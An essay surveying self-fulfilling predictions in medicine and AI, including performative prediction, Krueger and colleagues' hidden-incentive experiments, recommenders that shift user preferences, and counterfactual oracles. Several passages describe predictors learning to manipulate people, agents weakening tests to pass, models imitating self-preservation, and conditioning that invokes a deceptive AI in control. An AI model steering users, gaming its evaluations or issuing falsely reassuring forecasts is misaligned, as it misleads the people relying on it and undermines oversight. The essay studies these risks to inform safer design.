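Medicine has predictions that plausibly help to bring about the deaths they predict. After a bleed in the brain (an intracerebral hemorrhage), doctors often calculate an ICH score from 0 to 6, based on the patient's age and level of consciousness and on the size and location of the bleed. The score was meant to help them describe how severe a case is. Massad, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Association of the ICH Score With Withdrawal of Life‐Sustaining Treatment*, studied 12,426 patients in Florida whose scores were on record:

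| ICH score | Life support withdrawn | Withdrawn within 48 hours | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 12.7% | 2.4% | about 6% |
| 3–4 | 58.3% | 24.2% | about 40% |
| 5–6 | 72.8% | 50.8% | about 66% |

Of the 2,129 patients who died in the hospital, 73.1% had a record of doctors withdrawing life support. A researcher who checks the score against these deaths is therefore partly checking it against doctors' decisions, which the score may have influenced.

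Massad and colleagues can't say how much of this is due to the score, because patients with high scores are also much sicker, and doctors can see that without calculating a score. Doctors withdrew life support from 27.3% of patients with a recorded score and 24.7% of the roughly 48,000 patients in the registry without one. But 10.4% of the patients without a score are unaccounted for, and excluding them makes the two rates nearly identical. So recording a score doesn't seem to have made withdrawal more common overall. It could still have changed which patients had life support withdrawn, and doctors may have had a similar prognosis in mind for the patients without a recorded score.

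There is better evidence that early pessimism, whatever its source, affects survival. Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues (2021) report in *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose* that survival after these bleeds improved markedly at their center when it introduced a standard set of early treatments. A fall in do-not-resuscitate orders written in the first 24 hours accounted for much of the link between this change and survival.

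Doctors can't easily find out how often a pessimistic prognosis is wrong. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes a hypothetical patient, Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after his heart stopped. His doctors expect at best a very poor recovery, and they and his family agree to withdraw life support. The decision may well be reasonable, but if the prognosis was mistaken, nobody will learn from the mistake. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a self-fulfilling prophecy needn't change the outcome. If Hans would have died anyway, the prognosis changed only how he died. The doctors see him die after life support is withdrawn, and can't tell from this whether he would have survived with it.

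For *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025), 38 experts reviewed the cases of 1,431 patients who had died after cardiac arrest, either because doctors withdrew life support or from causes such as organ failure, where doctors might have limited treatment. Three or four experts discussed each case and then separately estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving the hospital alive if treatment had continued. At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 913 cases, but all the experts on a case did so in only 227, and they all put it at 10% or more in only 18. So the experts thought that most of these patients would have died anyway, though they knew how each case had ended and may have been too pessimistic themselves. These prognoses also came from doctors' judgment, not from a formula.

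Neither the ICH score nor a doctor is rewarded for accurate predictions, so these cases show influence without the incentive. But hospitals choose prediction models for their accuracy, and this can have a similar effect. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer center that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients. The center uses a model to predict who will survive for six months, and treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumors have worse prospects, but radiotherapy helps them most.

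Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumors, and 70% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of the patients with fast-growing tumors, 50% survive with treatment and 20% without. A model fitted while everyone received treatment predicts a survival probability of 0.7 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. If the center now treats only patients with a prediction above 0.6, overall survival falls from 60% to 45%, but the model becomes better at distinguishing survivors from non-survivors. The chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen non-survivor (counting ties as half) rises from 60% to 75%.

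A careful statistician would notice that the model predicts 50% survival for patients of whom only 20% survive. But if the statistician refits the model, it will predict 20% for them, doctors will go on withholding treatment, and the prediction will be accurate. The refitted model is what Perdomo and colleagues call stable, and its average log loss is 0.556 nats, an improvement on the 0.652 nats when everyone received treatment.

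*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such a model could also block later progress. Suppose a hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the model predicts a lower chance for stem-cell transplant patients, they never get ECMO. The technology might later improve enough to save many of them, but the hospital's records would not show it.

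A model can also look less accurate because it helped patients. If doctors give a preventive drug to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drug works, many of the predicted heart attacks won't happen. For a simple setting with two groups of patients and one treatment, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model changes either group's outcomes, even for the better, its probabilities can't be correct both before and after doctors start using it.

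## Whether training leads a predictor to use its influence

At the bakery where customers respond gradually, a forecast of 0.82 gets the best expected log score, although the accurate forecast is 0.6. A person who knew how customers respond could work this out, but a program will forecast 0.82 only if its training leads it to do so. Two training procedures that use the same score can lead the same program to different forecasts, so a predictor trained on a score that rewards influence may never use its influence.

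### Better predictions and easier data

Most machine-learning programs learn by gradient descent. For each of the program's parameters, the training algorithm estimates how much the average loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient, which the algorithm uses to adjust the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

If the program also influences its data, changing a parameter affects the loss in two ways. Let θ be the parameters, ℓ(z; θ) the loss on a data point z, and p(z | θ) the probability of z once people are using the program. Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, write the gradient as a sum, which in simplified notation is

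average of ∇ℓ(z; θ) + average of ℓ(z; θ) ∇ln p(z | θ)

The first part, the prediction term, measures how the program could predict better with the data held fixed. The second part, the influence term, measures how the data would change. Changing θ changes the probability of each data point by ∇p, which equals p times ∇ln p, so this effect is also an average over the data. Following the influence term downhill makes high-loss data points rarer.

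The bakery sells out with probability 0.3 + 0.5q when the forecast is q. At the accurate forecast of 0.6, the prediction term is zero, because no other forecast fits a 60% chance better. The influence term is −0.5 × ln(0.6/0.4), or −0.20, so raising the forecast would still lower the loss. At a forecast of 0.82, the prediction term is about 0.75 and the influence term about −0.76, so they almost cancel.

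*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls the two ways of reducing a loss "learning" and "steering". Testing a new model on the data the old model produced separates the two. Suppose the website replaces its forecast of 0.6 with 0.82. On the old data, where the bakery sold out 60% of the time, the new forecast has a loss of 0.805 nats, which is 0.132 worse than before. On the data the new forecast produces, its loss is 0.638. Steering therefore lowers the loss by 0.167, which more than offsets the worse prediction.

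Logged data can't change while engineers fit a program to it, so the algorithm follows only the prediction term. This holds even if earlier forecasts influenced the data, so repeated retraining brings the website back to the stable forecast of 0.6 even if it starts at 0.82. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining doesn't generally leave an optimal model unchanged.

Ignoring the influence term can also be a mistake. Hamaguchi and colleagues describe a seller who sets profit margins to maximize daily profit. With sales held fixed, a higher margin always means more profit, so a seller who followed only the prediction term would keep raising prices while customers left. Hamaguchi and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that follows both terms. It repeatedly deploys slightly different versions of the model and measures how the data change. At each step, the basic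 algorithm needs the current model and two variants for every parameter, which makes 21 versions for a model with ten parameters. A model with a billion parameters would need about two billion, so nobody will apply this method to a large neural network by accident.

Other procedures can respond to influence without calculating the influence term. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if high reward follows it. If the algorithm counts later rewards, an action gets credit for any change it caused that raised those rewards, and the algorithm doesn't need a model of how the action caused the change.

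Choosing among programs by how well they do in use has a similar effect. Suppose a company runs forecasters in ten towns, each with a bakery like the one with the threshold, where a forecast of 0.8 or more causes a rush. Each forecaster learns only from its own town's logged data, and none follows the influence term. Depending on where they started, five have settled at 0.5 and five at 0.95. Once a month the company replaces the two forecasters with the worst scores with copies of the two with the best. The forecasters at 0.95 have an expected loss of 0.199 nats and the others 0.693, so within three months all ten towns will probably have a rush every morning. This is much the same result as if the forecasters had followed the influence term.

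### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether training leads a learning system to use its influence over its inputs. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system causes. In their terms, the system has an incentive to cause such a shift if the shift would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the system wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. Changing the training algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive even when the performance measure stays the same.

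Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers each round and receives a penalty equal to its total squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both then gives an average penalty of 2 per round. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the one number receives an average penalty of about 1.25 for it and none for the other. Making one prediction worse lowers the total penalty because it makes the other number as predictable as a dark room. Krueger and colleagues count this behavior as failing the test.

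In the other environment, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but it costs a full point in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the algorithm to count only the current reward, so a learner that behaves as intended will defect. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates, because it has then learned to improve its own future situation. (Cooperation isn't bad in itself. It stands for any influence that the designers meant the learner to ignore.)

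Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests, almost never acting on the hidden incentive. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still learned only from its current loss or reward. But with large populations, these learners often failed both tests. The populations in the prisoner's dilemma had 10, 100 or 1,000 learners, and failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between rounds of copying. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well through its influence, and frequent copying spreads that learner's behavior.

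Some learners failed even when the interval was a single round, so selection over longer periods can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also acts on a correlation between a learner's present and past behavior. In a population of cooperators, everyone earns 0 each round. A learner that switches to defecting earns 0.5 in its first round, because its previous move was to cooperate, and −0.5 in every round after that. The cooperators then outscore it, although cooperating never increases a learner's payoff in the same round.

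They ran two further experiments to separate the two explanations. The first replaced population-based training with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusted the learners to maximize their total reward over an interval. These learners cooperated only when the interval was longer than one round, as expected if the longer period was responsible. The second used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running average of the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. There was no population, and the agent again counted only the current reward.

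When a Q-learning agent repeats a move several times in a row, it mostly experiences either cooperation that follows cooperation, which earns 0, or defection that follows defection, which earns −0.5. Cooperating can then look as good as defecting when averaged over the agent's experience. In 10 of 30 runs, the agents mostly cooperated, and this persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. But every agent learned to defect unless Krueger and colleagues started it after a cooperative move and gave it one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. So correlation alone can reveal the incentive, but here it needed a carefully chosen starting point.

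### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call context swapping. Several learners train in separate copies of the environment, and after each step every learner moves to the next copy. If a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the extra point. A learner can no longer gain an advantage over the others by improving its surroundings, because it leaves before it can benefit.

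In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior nearly to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. None of the Q-learning agents that used context swapping settled into cooperating most of the time.

The remedy failed in a more realistic setting, a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrives, a small neural network recommends an article, and the user clicks on something. The network learns from the clicks by ordinary supervised learning. Seeing an article raises a user's interest in that type, and users return more often when they like what the site shows them. The network can therefore become more accurate by predicting clicks better, by changing what users like, or by driving away users who are hard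 to predict.

Over 20 trials, Krueger and colleagues compared groups of 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps. With selection, the recommenders learned faster and became more accurate. The mix of users also changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the site.

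More accurate recommenders might cause more change as a side effect, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those that had gone through selection caused more change than the others when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was low. This suggests that only fairly good predictors benefited from influencing their users.

Context swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed under population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues explain that the copies of the site diverge, so a recommender keeps moving to users who need different recommendations. The method works when all the copies stay alike, which is unlikely if each copy contains people.

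The simulation can't show how much real users change, because Krueger and colleagues wrote the rules for how its users changed. In their simulation, loyalty changed ten times as fast as interests, and the results held only when loyalty changed faster than interests and the site started with a roughly even mix of users. The experiments do show that the training algorithm can determine whether a predictor uses its influence, even when the measure of success stays the same.

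### Do real recommenders make people more predictable?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell claims that something like this already happens on social media. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that algorithms that select content to maximize clicks will learn to manipulate people "to make them more predictable in their clicking behaviour". He adds that this may be contributing to polarization and extremism. The only source he cites for the manipulation is a 2019 magazine article that he co-wrote.

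The argument needs some care, because a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but earns the platform nothing. Making people predictable helps a recommender maximize clicks only if it can then show them more of what they will click on. The recommenders in Krueger and colleagues' simulation were closer to the dark room case, since selection favored correct predictions whatever the users chose.

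Simulations support the claim that a recommender can learn to change its users. Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a simulation in which showing people many political posts from the opposing side could make them more polarized. They trained a Q-learning recommender to choose the posts, and it learned to change its users to get more reward. They deliberately built this opportunity into the simulation, so the result shows that a standard type of algorithm can find it, but not how often it exists on real platforms.

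In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences shifted in response to the recommendations they saw. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point. A myopic recommender, which optimized only for users' current preferences, pushed them in the same direction but less strongly. When users saw random recommendations, their preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

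Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender by how much the changes in its users differed from changes the researchers considered safe, such as the drift under random recommendations. The long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender explicitly penalized for causing such differences. Looking ahead made the problem worse in this simulation, but a recommender could change users substantially without looking ahead.

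This makes real platforms hard to interpret. If people's tastes become narrower after a year on a video site, the site may have learned that narrower tastes bring in more clicks later. Or it may have shown people each day what they were most likely to click on, and narrowed their tastes as a side effect. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that when an algorithm keeps updating, it is hard to know whether the algorithm has learned about its users, the users have changed by themselves, or the algorithm has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

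The field studies that Krueger and colleagues review have the same limitation. They measured what people saw or how their views differed, but did not test whether people had become easier to predict, or whether a company's training procedure had favored a recommender for that reason. One found that the range of items a recommender system offered its users narrowed over time. A study of 50,000 internet users in the United States found that heavier users of social media and search engines saw more opposing views but were also further apart ideologically. Facebook's researchers found that the news feed algorithm affected the similarity of the posts people saw almost as much as their choice of friends did.

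Russell's mechanism also depends on how companies train their systems. Carroll and colleagues say that recommenders have traditionally been myopic, although companies including YouTube and Meta have increasingly used reinforcement learning, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. A useful experiment would compare two kinds of content that people are equally likely to click on today, only one of which makes them more predictable later. If training came to favor the content that makes people more predictable, Russell's explanation would have strong support. If it favored neither, any narrowing of tastes would more likely be a side effect of optimizing for immediate clicks.

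Russell's claim is therefore plausible for recommenders that companies train on long-term engagement, and simulations show that it could be true. But the evidence falls well short of showing that social media algorithms in general already do what he describes.

### Acting on optimistic beliefs and planning to avoid error

The recommenders in these simulations were rewarded for clicks or selected for accuracy. The dark room problem instead concerns an agent that itself minimizes prediction error, and two quite different algorithms fit that description.

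In one algorithm, the agent builds its goals into its beliefs and then acts as it believes it will act. For example, it predicts an arm movement and its reflexes carry it out. The agent reduces the gap between an optimistic belief and the present state of the world. In principle, it would behave the same way if it kept accurate beliefs and separate desires.

In the other algorithm, the agent estimates how large its prediction errors would be under each available plan and chooses the plan with the smallest estimate. Such an agent might read a textbook to improve its predictions, or lock itself in a dark room to have less to predict. This algorithm takes far more computation than the first because the agent has to forecast its own errors. Evidence that people use the first algorithm to move their arms doesn't support the claim that they plan their lives with the second.

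The difference matters for language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text and write by choosing from their own predictions. Suppose a user asks for a story. A model that acts on its predictions will write one, because stories usually follow such requests in the texts it learned from. A model that planned to reduce its future prediction errors might instead recite the alphabet over and over, since each letter is easy to predict from the last. Both would be minimizing prediction error in some sense, but only the second would be choosing its output to make later inputs easier to predict, as in the dark room problem.

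Training on logged text does not reward a model for favoring the alphabet. The texts are fixed, so the model's loss is lowest when it gives stories and alphabets the probabilities they have in those texts. This is the prediction term again. The model would learn to recite the alphabet only if a later stage of training rewarded it for producing text it can easily predict, as training on the model's own confidence does.

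### A loss is not a goal

There is a general objection to the idea that AI predictors will try to simplify the world. Engineers use a number called the loss to adjust a program during training, but the finished program may have a low loss without representing the loss anywhere, let alone having the goal of keeping it low. For example, a weather model trained to reduce squared error doesn't have the goal of making the weather more settled. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) notes that many researchers who study language models treat the trained model and the training process as distinct, so the model need not share the objective that produced it.

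The objection is correct about wanting, but a program can use its influence without wanting anything. In Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each learner's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting. Nobody would say that this number had a goal, yet population-based training favored numbers that led to cooperation, because learners with those numbers scored better. Predicting what the learners would do required knowing how training compared them, not whether they had goals.

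This reply applies only when the training procedure responds to the effects of influence. If engineers fit a forecaster to old records and never choose between versions by how well they do in use, the procedure gives no advantage to a forecaster that changes what it predicts, but it doesn't rule one out either. Suppose two programs make identical predictions on every logged example, but the second would also try to make the world easier to predict if it had the chance. Both have the same loss on the logged data, so engineers can't use that loss to tell them apart. The objection shows that training for accuracy doesn't automatically produce the second program, but an argument that training never produces it would need some other basis, such as evidence about how neural networks generalize.

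Krueger and colleagues also distinguish between removing an incentive and hiding it. A program that could see its test questions would have an incentive to memorize the answers. Engineers usually hide this incentive by keeping the test data out of training, but it would return if someone put the data back. Similarly, training only on logged data can hide the incentive to influence users. A company that starts choosing between versions of its model by their accuracy with live users may reveal that incentive, possibly without anyone noticing that the objective has in effect changed.

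### Language models and the missing loop

Kulveit and colleagues argue that language models are already much like the agents that active inference describes. They have a generative model of their input, and training reduces their prediction error. Their output also affects the world, since people publish it, follow the advice in it, pick up ideas from it and connect it to other software. Some of these effects end up in the text that developers use to train later models. In 2023, Kulveit and colleagues thought the main thing missing was a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results, since developers trained a new generation only about once a year and mostly didn't feed the results of a model's actions back into training.

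Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways to tighten the loop between a model's outputs and its training data. Developers might train the next model on published text that earlier models had written, fine-tune a model on its conversations with users, or update it continuously as people responded to it. The researchers predicted that closing the loop would lead models to change the world to match their predictions, with minimizing prediction error as their only objective.

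Retraining more often isn't enough to make a predictor use its influence, because the training procedure must also give the model credit for that influence. If the website retrains the bakery's forecaster on logged sales every day instead of once a year, the forecasts approach 0.6 sooner, but the retraining still doesn't push them on to 0.82.

The same applies to language models that learn from text written by earlier models. If this text is more uniform than human writing, the web may become easier for later models to predict, which would lower their loss. The earlier models would have caused this, but gradient descent on the collected text treats the text as given and doesn't reward any model for having made it uniform. Choosing between models could reward this kind of influence. Suppose a company tests five chatbots with separate groups of users and keeps the one that best predicts its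 own users' next messages. The company may end up with the chatbot whose users have fallen into the most repetitive conversations.

Kulveit and colleagues recognized that models could already see some results of their actions without any change to their training, for example by searching the web. Such feedback has since become much more common, because many language models now work as agents that use tools. A coding agent can run a program, read the error message, edit the code and run it again. Its observations depend on its actions, so acting and perceiving form a tight loop while it is running.

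But the agent's parameters usually stay fixed during such a run, so no algorithm is adjusting them to reduce its prediction errors. The agent uses the error message because its earlier training made it good at using such information. Using a tool wouldn't by itself give the agent a tendency to avoid unpredictable results. If its earlier training did, a coding task would give it many chances to show that tendency, for example by running only programs whose output it could already predict.

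Feedback through later training data does change the parameters, but often after a long delay, and the data also contains contributions from many people. What the model learns depends on how developers use the records. If they train a model to imitate its successful conversations, choosing which conversations count as successful is a form of selection. If a conversation counts as successful when users rate it highly, the model may learn to influence the ratings. Krueger and colleagues warned that a system trained on human feedback could improve its performance by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

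Developers also train tool-using agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for completing tasks. This training does credit an agent for its influence on the world, as developers intend, since fixing a program means changing it. But accurate prediction matters only when it helps complete the task, so an agent gets no reward just for making a program's output more predictable. If the reward depends on a set of tests, the agent may learn to weaken the tests instead of completing the task, which changes the conditions of its own evaluation much as the forecaster at 0.82 does.

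Kulveit and colleagues correctly expected that developers would have commercial reasons to connect language models more closely to the results of their actions. Their more specific prediction, that minimizing prediction error would by itself lead models to change the world, is much harder to assess. If an agent trained on task reward rearranges its environment, the reward is the obvious explanation, even if the environment also becomes more predictable. A test would need a model whose training rewarded only accurate prediction and gave it credit for how its earlier outputs affected later data. The unit test with two random numbers meets these conditions on a tiny scale when it includes population-based training. For language models, researchers could let several copies of a model each write to its own group of users and score the copies only on how well they predict the replies. They could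 then check whether the groups that talk to the highest-scoring copies become more predictable than groups that talk to an unselected copy.

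## What the replies offer designers of AI predictors

A designer who wants to stop a predictor from making the world more predictable can arrange the scoring so that the predictor gains nothing from its influence, which no animal can do. Copying whatever keeps animals out of dark rooms would be harder. Defenders of predictive processing have pointed to fixed preferences, curiosity, and expectations shaped by evolution. Preferences and curiosity would each give an artificial predictor new reasons to influence people, and AI developers have no close substitute for evolution.

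### Building in preferences

Suppose a newspaper's AI announces a probability q that a bank will suffer a run, and the chance of a run is then 0.1 + 0.5q. Only a forecast of 0.2 matches the chance it produces. Now suppose the designers give the AI a strong preference for the bank's survival. If this preference outweighs accuracy, the AI does best by announcing 0, which lowers the chance of a run to 0.1 but falsely reassures readers that there is no risk.

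*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) discusses how people might safely use large language models as predictors of the world. It says that if designers could specify which outcomes were desirable, they could reward forecasts that bring those outcomes about, but they would then effectively be building an agent. An oracle was attractive partly because nobody had to specify what a good future looks like. Designers who use a target distribution have to specify this after all, and the AI will work towards any mistake in that distribution.

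Some active inference researchers accept that they are building agents and try to make them safe. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) defines an agent as aligned with a person if it has high model evidence under that person's model of the world. Model evidence is the probability a model gives to what happens, so an aligned agent's behavior has low surprisal for the person. The agent would learn what the person prefers and expects instead of getting its target from a programmer.

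This would work well if people's models described the world as they want it to be, which is how active inference treats them. But a tenant may expect the landlord to ignore a broken boiler and still want it fixed, and an agent that conformed to the tenant's expectations would ignore the boiler too. An agent could also become less surprising by changing what the person expects. If an assistant suggests the same five meals every week until its user expects nothing else, its suggestions have very low surprisal, and the user is in something like a dark room. To rule this out, the definition would need to specify which changes to a person's model the agent may cause.

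*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* also argues that minimizing expected free energy promotes caution, because the risk term steers an agent away from outcomes that have a low probability under its preferences. How cautious the agent is depends on how low those probabilities are. Suppose its preferences assign probabilities of 0.9 to finishing a task, 0.099 to leaving it unfinished and 0.001 to causing an accident, and that there is no ambiguity. A plan that is certain to leave the task unfinished has a risk of 2.31. A plan with an 80% chance of finishing the task and a 20% chance of causing an accident has a risk of 0.97, so the agent chooses it. It would choose the safe plan only if its preferred probability for an accident were below about one in 800,000, and the formula doesn't require the designer to pick a number that small.

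### Building in curiosity

Curiosity has a different drawback, which is that it can favor inaccurate forecasts. Suppose a website announces a probability q that a bakery will sell out, and gives equal weight to two theories. In the first, customers ignore the forecast and the bakery sells out 60% of the time. In the second, customers react to the forecast and the bakery sells out with probability 0.3 + 0.5q. Announcing 0.6 would give no information about which theory is right, since both then predict a 60% chance. Announcing 1 has an expected information gain of 0.024 nats, and announcing 0 has a gain of 0.046. Of these three forecasts, a website that maximized information gain would therefore announce 0, even though the bakery would then have a 60% chance of selling out under the first theory and a 30% chance under the second.

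A website that valued only information would therefore start by telling customers that the bakery is certain not to sell out, although by its own estimate the chance of selling out is at least 30%. It would have a reason to experiment on customers, though none to make them predictable. Medical researchers also experiment on people, but they ask for consent and don't present the experiment as their best estimate. Designers could limit a predictor's curiosity to questions it can settle without showing anyone a forecast, such as which old records to read next. That would be safer, but the predictor could still gain by influencing the people who read its forecasts.

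### What training supplies instead of evolution

Animals have expectations that keep them alive because evolution eliminated animals with worse ones. An artificial predictor has no body to maintain. A company supplies its electricity whether the world outside is lively or dull, so it is permanently in something like Sun and Firestone's Homeostatic Room. The argument that a dark room eventually becomes surprising because its occupant gets hungry doesn't apply to it. If a forecaster makes a town's behavior more regular in a way that harms the town, the forecaster still gets a better score.

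Companies select predictors for accuracy, sales or user ratings. This kind of selection can favor predictors that influence their inputs, as it did with the forecasters that caused a rush at the bakery in every town.

A language model's expectations come mostly from human writing. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training a model to imitate that writing plausibly leads it to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. They add that later training makes this worse when it rewards answers for their effect on the people who grade them. If they are right, a model can pick up the drives that kept the people who wrote its training text alive, even though it has no body to protect.

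Other differences between predictors and animals help the designer. A predictor may never act, as when a historian uses one to estimate the dates of old letters. It can learn from a fixed set of records, whereas what an animal observes always depends partly on where it has gone. Training on fixed records doesn't reward a predictor for influencing events, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that it doesn't discourage the predictor from considering its influence either. The records also include people's reasoning about how their own predictions will change events, which a language model might learn to imitate.

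Removing a predictor's incentive to influence outcomes also doesn't stop its forecasts from influencing them. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) observes that an oracle that doesn't understand its own situation could still give advice that becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. The ICH score for brain bleeds is a formula with no goals, yet it may affect which patients doctors keep alive. Designers therefore have to consider what effects a forecast will have when people read it, as well as what incentive the predictor has to announce it.

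### Grading answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle" that earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer. After the oracle answers a question, a random process occasionally erases the answer before anyone can read it. An automatic system keeps a hidden copy, waits to see what happens, and scores the answer. The rest of the time, the oracle's operators shut it down with a reward of zero and only then read what it wrote. The reward is

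R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle can't affect F in the cases that count, because nobody has read o. The ordinary argument for honesty therefore applies again, and the oracle does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer.

At the bakery where a forecast of 0.8 or more causes a rush, the log score favors announcing 0.95. A counterfactual oracle would announce 0.5, the chance that the bakery sells out when nobody sees a forecast. A forecast of 0.5 doesn't change anyone's plans, so it remains accurate after customers read it.

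In other cases the answer becomes wrong when people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the forecasts were erased before anyone saw them, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If investors saw them, each company's profit was 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for published ones. For a company whose usual profit was 6, it learned to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent forecast, which would have come true when published, was 10.5. An investor could reasonably complain about the error, although the network had correctly forecast what it was rewarded for forecasting.

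A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen without its forecast, which is often more useful than a forecast that accounts for its own effects. Suppose a heart patient has a 40% risk, which falls to 20% if a forecast of at least 30% leads doctors to prescribe a drug. The oracle would answer 40%, so the patient would get the drug. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) says people want this from an oracle that identifies future risks, since a good warning should become a self-negating prophecy.

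But if the hospital erases one warning in a hundred, one patient in a hundred depends on the doctors noticing the danger without it. Erasing fewer warnings slows learning, because the oracle learns only from erased answers. At 1%, ten thousand questions provide about a hundred graded answers, and an answer about the next ten years can't be graded until those years have passed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the oracle uses for planning. Doctors then receive every warning, but the hospital has no erased cases to show whether the model is right about what happens when nobody reads one.

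The automatic system must also be able to grade the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if researchers test the treatment after an erasure. And if people respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, the first oracle should predict a world in which they have read the second one's answer. A newspaper that follows the rules could therefore still get forecasts that assume everyone is reading a rival newspaper's forecasts.

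Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a "low-bandwidth oracle", which can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. The short list makes it harder for the oracle to manipulate people with a clever message, but it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. If the list for the bakery contained only 0.5 and 0.95, an oracle rewarded by the log score would still choose 0.95 and cause the rush. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the worst questions for such an oracle are those where it can make an unlikely answer likely just by giving it.

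### Asking about a world without the forecast

Hubinger and colleagues consider changing what a language model is asked to predict instead of changing its reward. The user supplies text or other observations, and the model takes them as given and predicts what would go with them. For example, a researcher might supply the title page of a scientific report and read the report that the model predicts.

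They worry that such a model might choose a forecast because of its effects. In their example, a model predicts that share prices will fall, and they do because its users sell. They also warn that predictable worlds are generally not good ones, since living people are harder to predict than dead ones. People would refuse to carry out a plan they expected to end in disaster, but this only pushes the model toward futures that are predictable and look good to whoever reads the forecast. A forecast of a bad outcome can also still come true when no individual benefits by resisting it, as when an investor who hears that prices will fall is better off selling.

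One remedy is to condition the model's predictions on nobody reading its output. But a good predictor will then assign more probability to whatever would explain why nobody reads it. Suppose the model initially assigns a 0.1% probability to a deceptive AI having taken control, in which case certainly nobody would read the output. Otherwise, the probability that nobody reads it is 0.01%. Conditioning on nobody reading the output raises the probability of a deceptive AI from 0.1% to 91%. The model may then predict what such an AI would write, which is dangerous to show to users.

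Hubinger and colleagues suggest making the assumption less strange. People could commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator produces a certain result, and the model could assume that this result has come up. If it comes up 1% of the time whoever is in control, the probability of a deceptive AI stays at 0.1%. But if the model assumes that a deceptive AI would have tampered with the generator, the probability rises to 9%. Like the counterfactual oracle, the method is also vulnerable to other predictors, because another AI might work out what this one would have said and tell people, so the forecast could influence them even though they never read the output. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the model probably has to predict a world with no powerful AI.

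Users could also ask only about the past, which a forecast can't affect. They might ask about the months between the model's last training data and its construction, or about an alternative version of an earlier period. This rules out most of the questions people want forecasts for. It also isn't completely safe, because the model has information that it exists and might assign more probability to versions of the past that lead to its construction.

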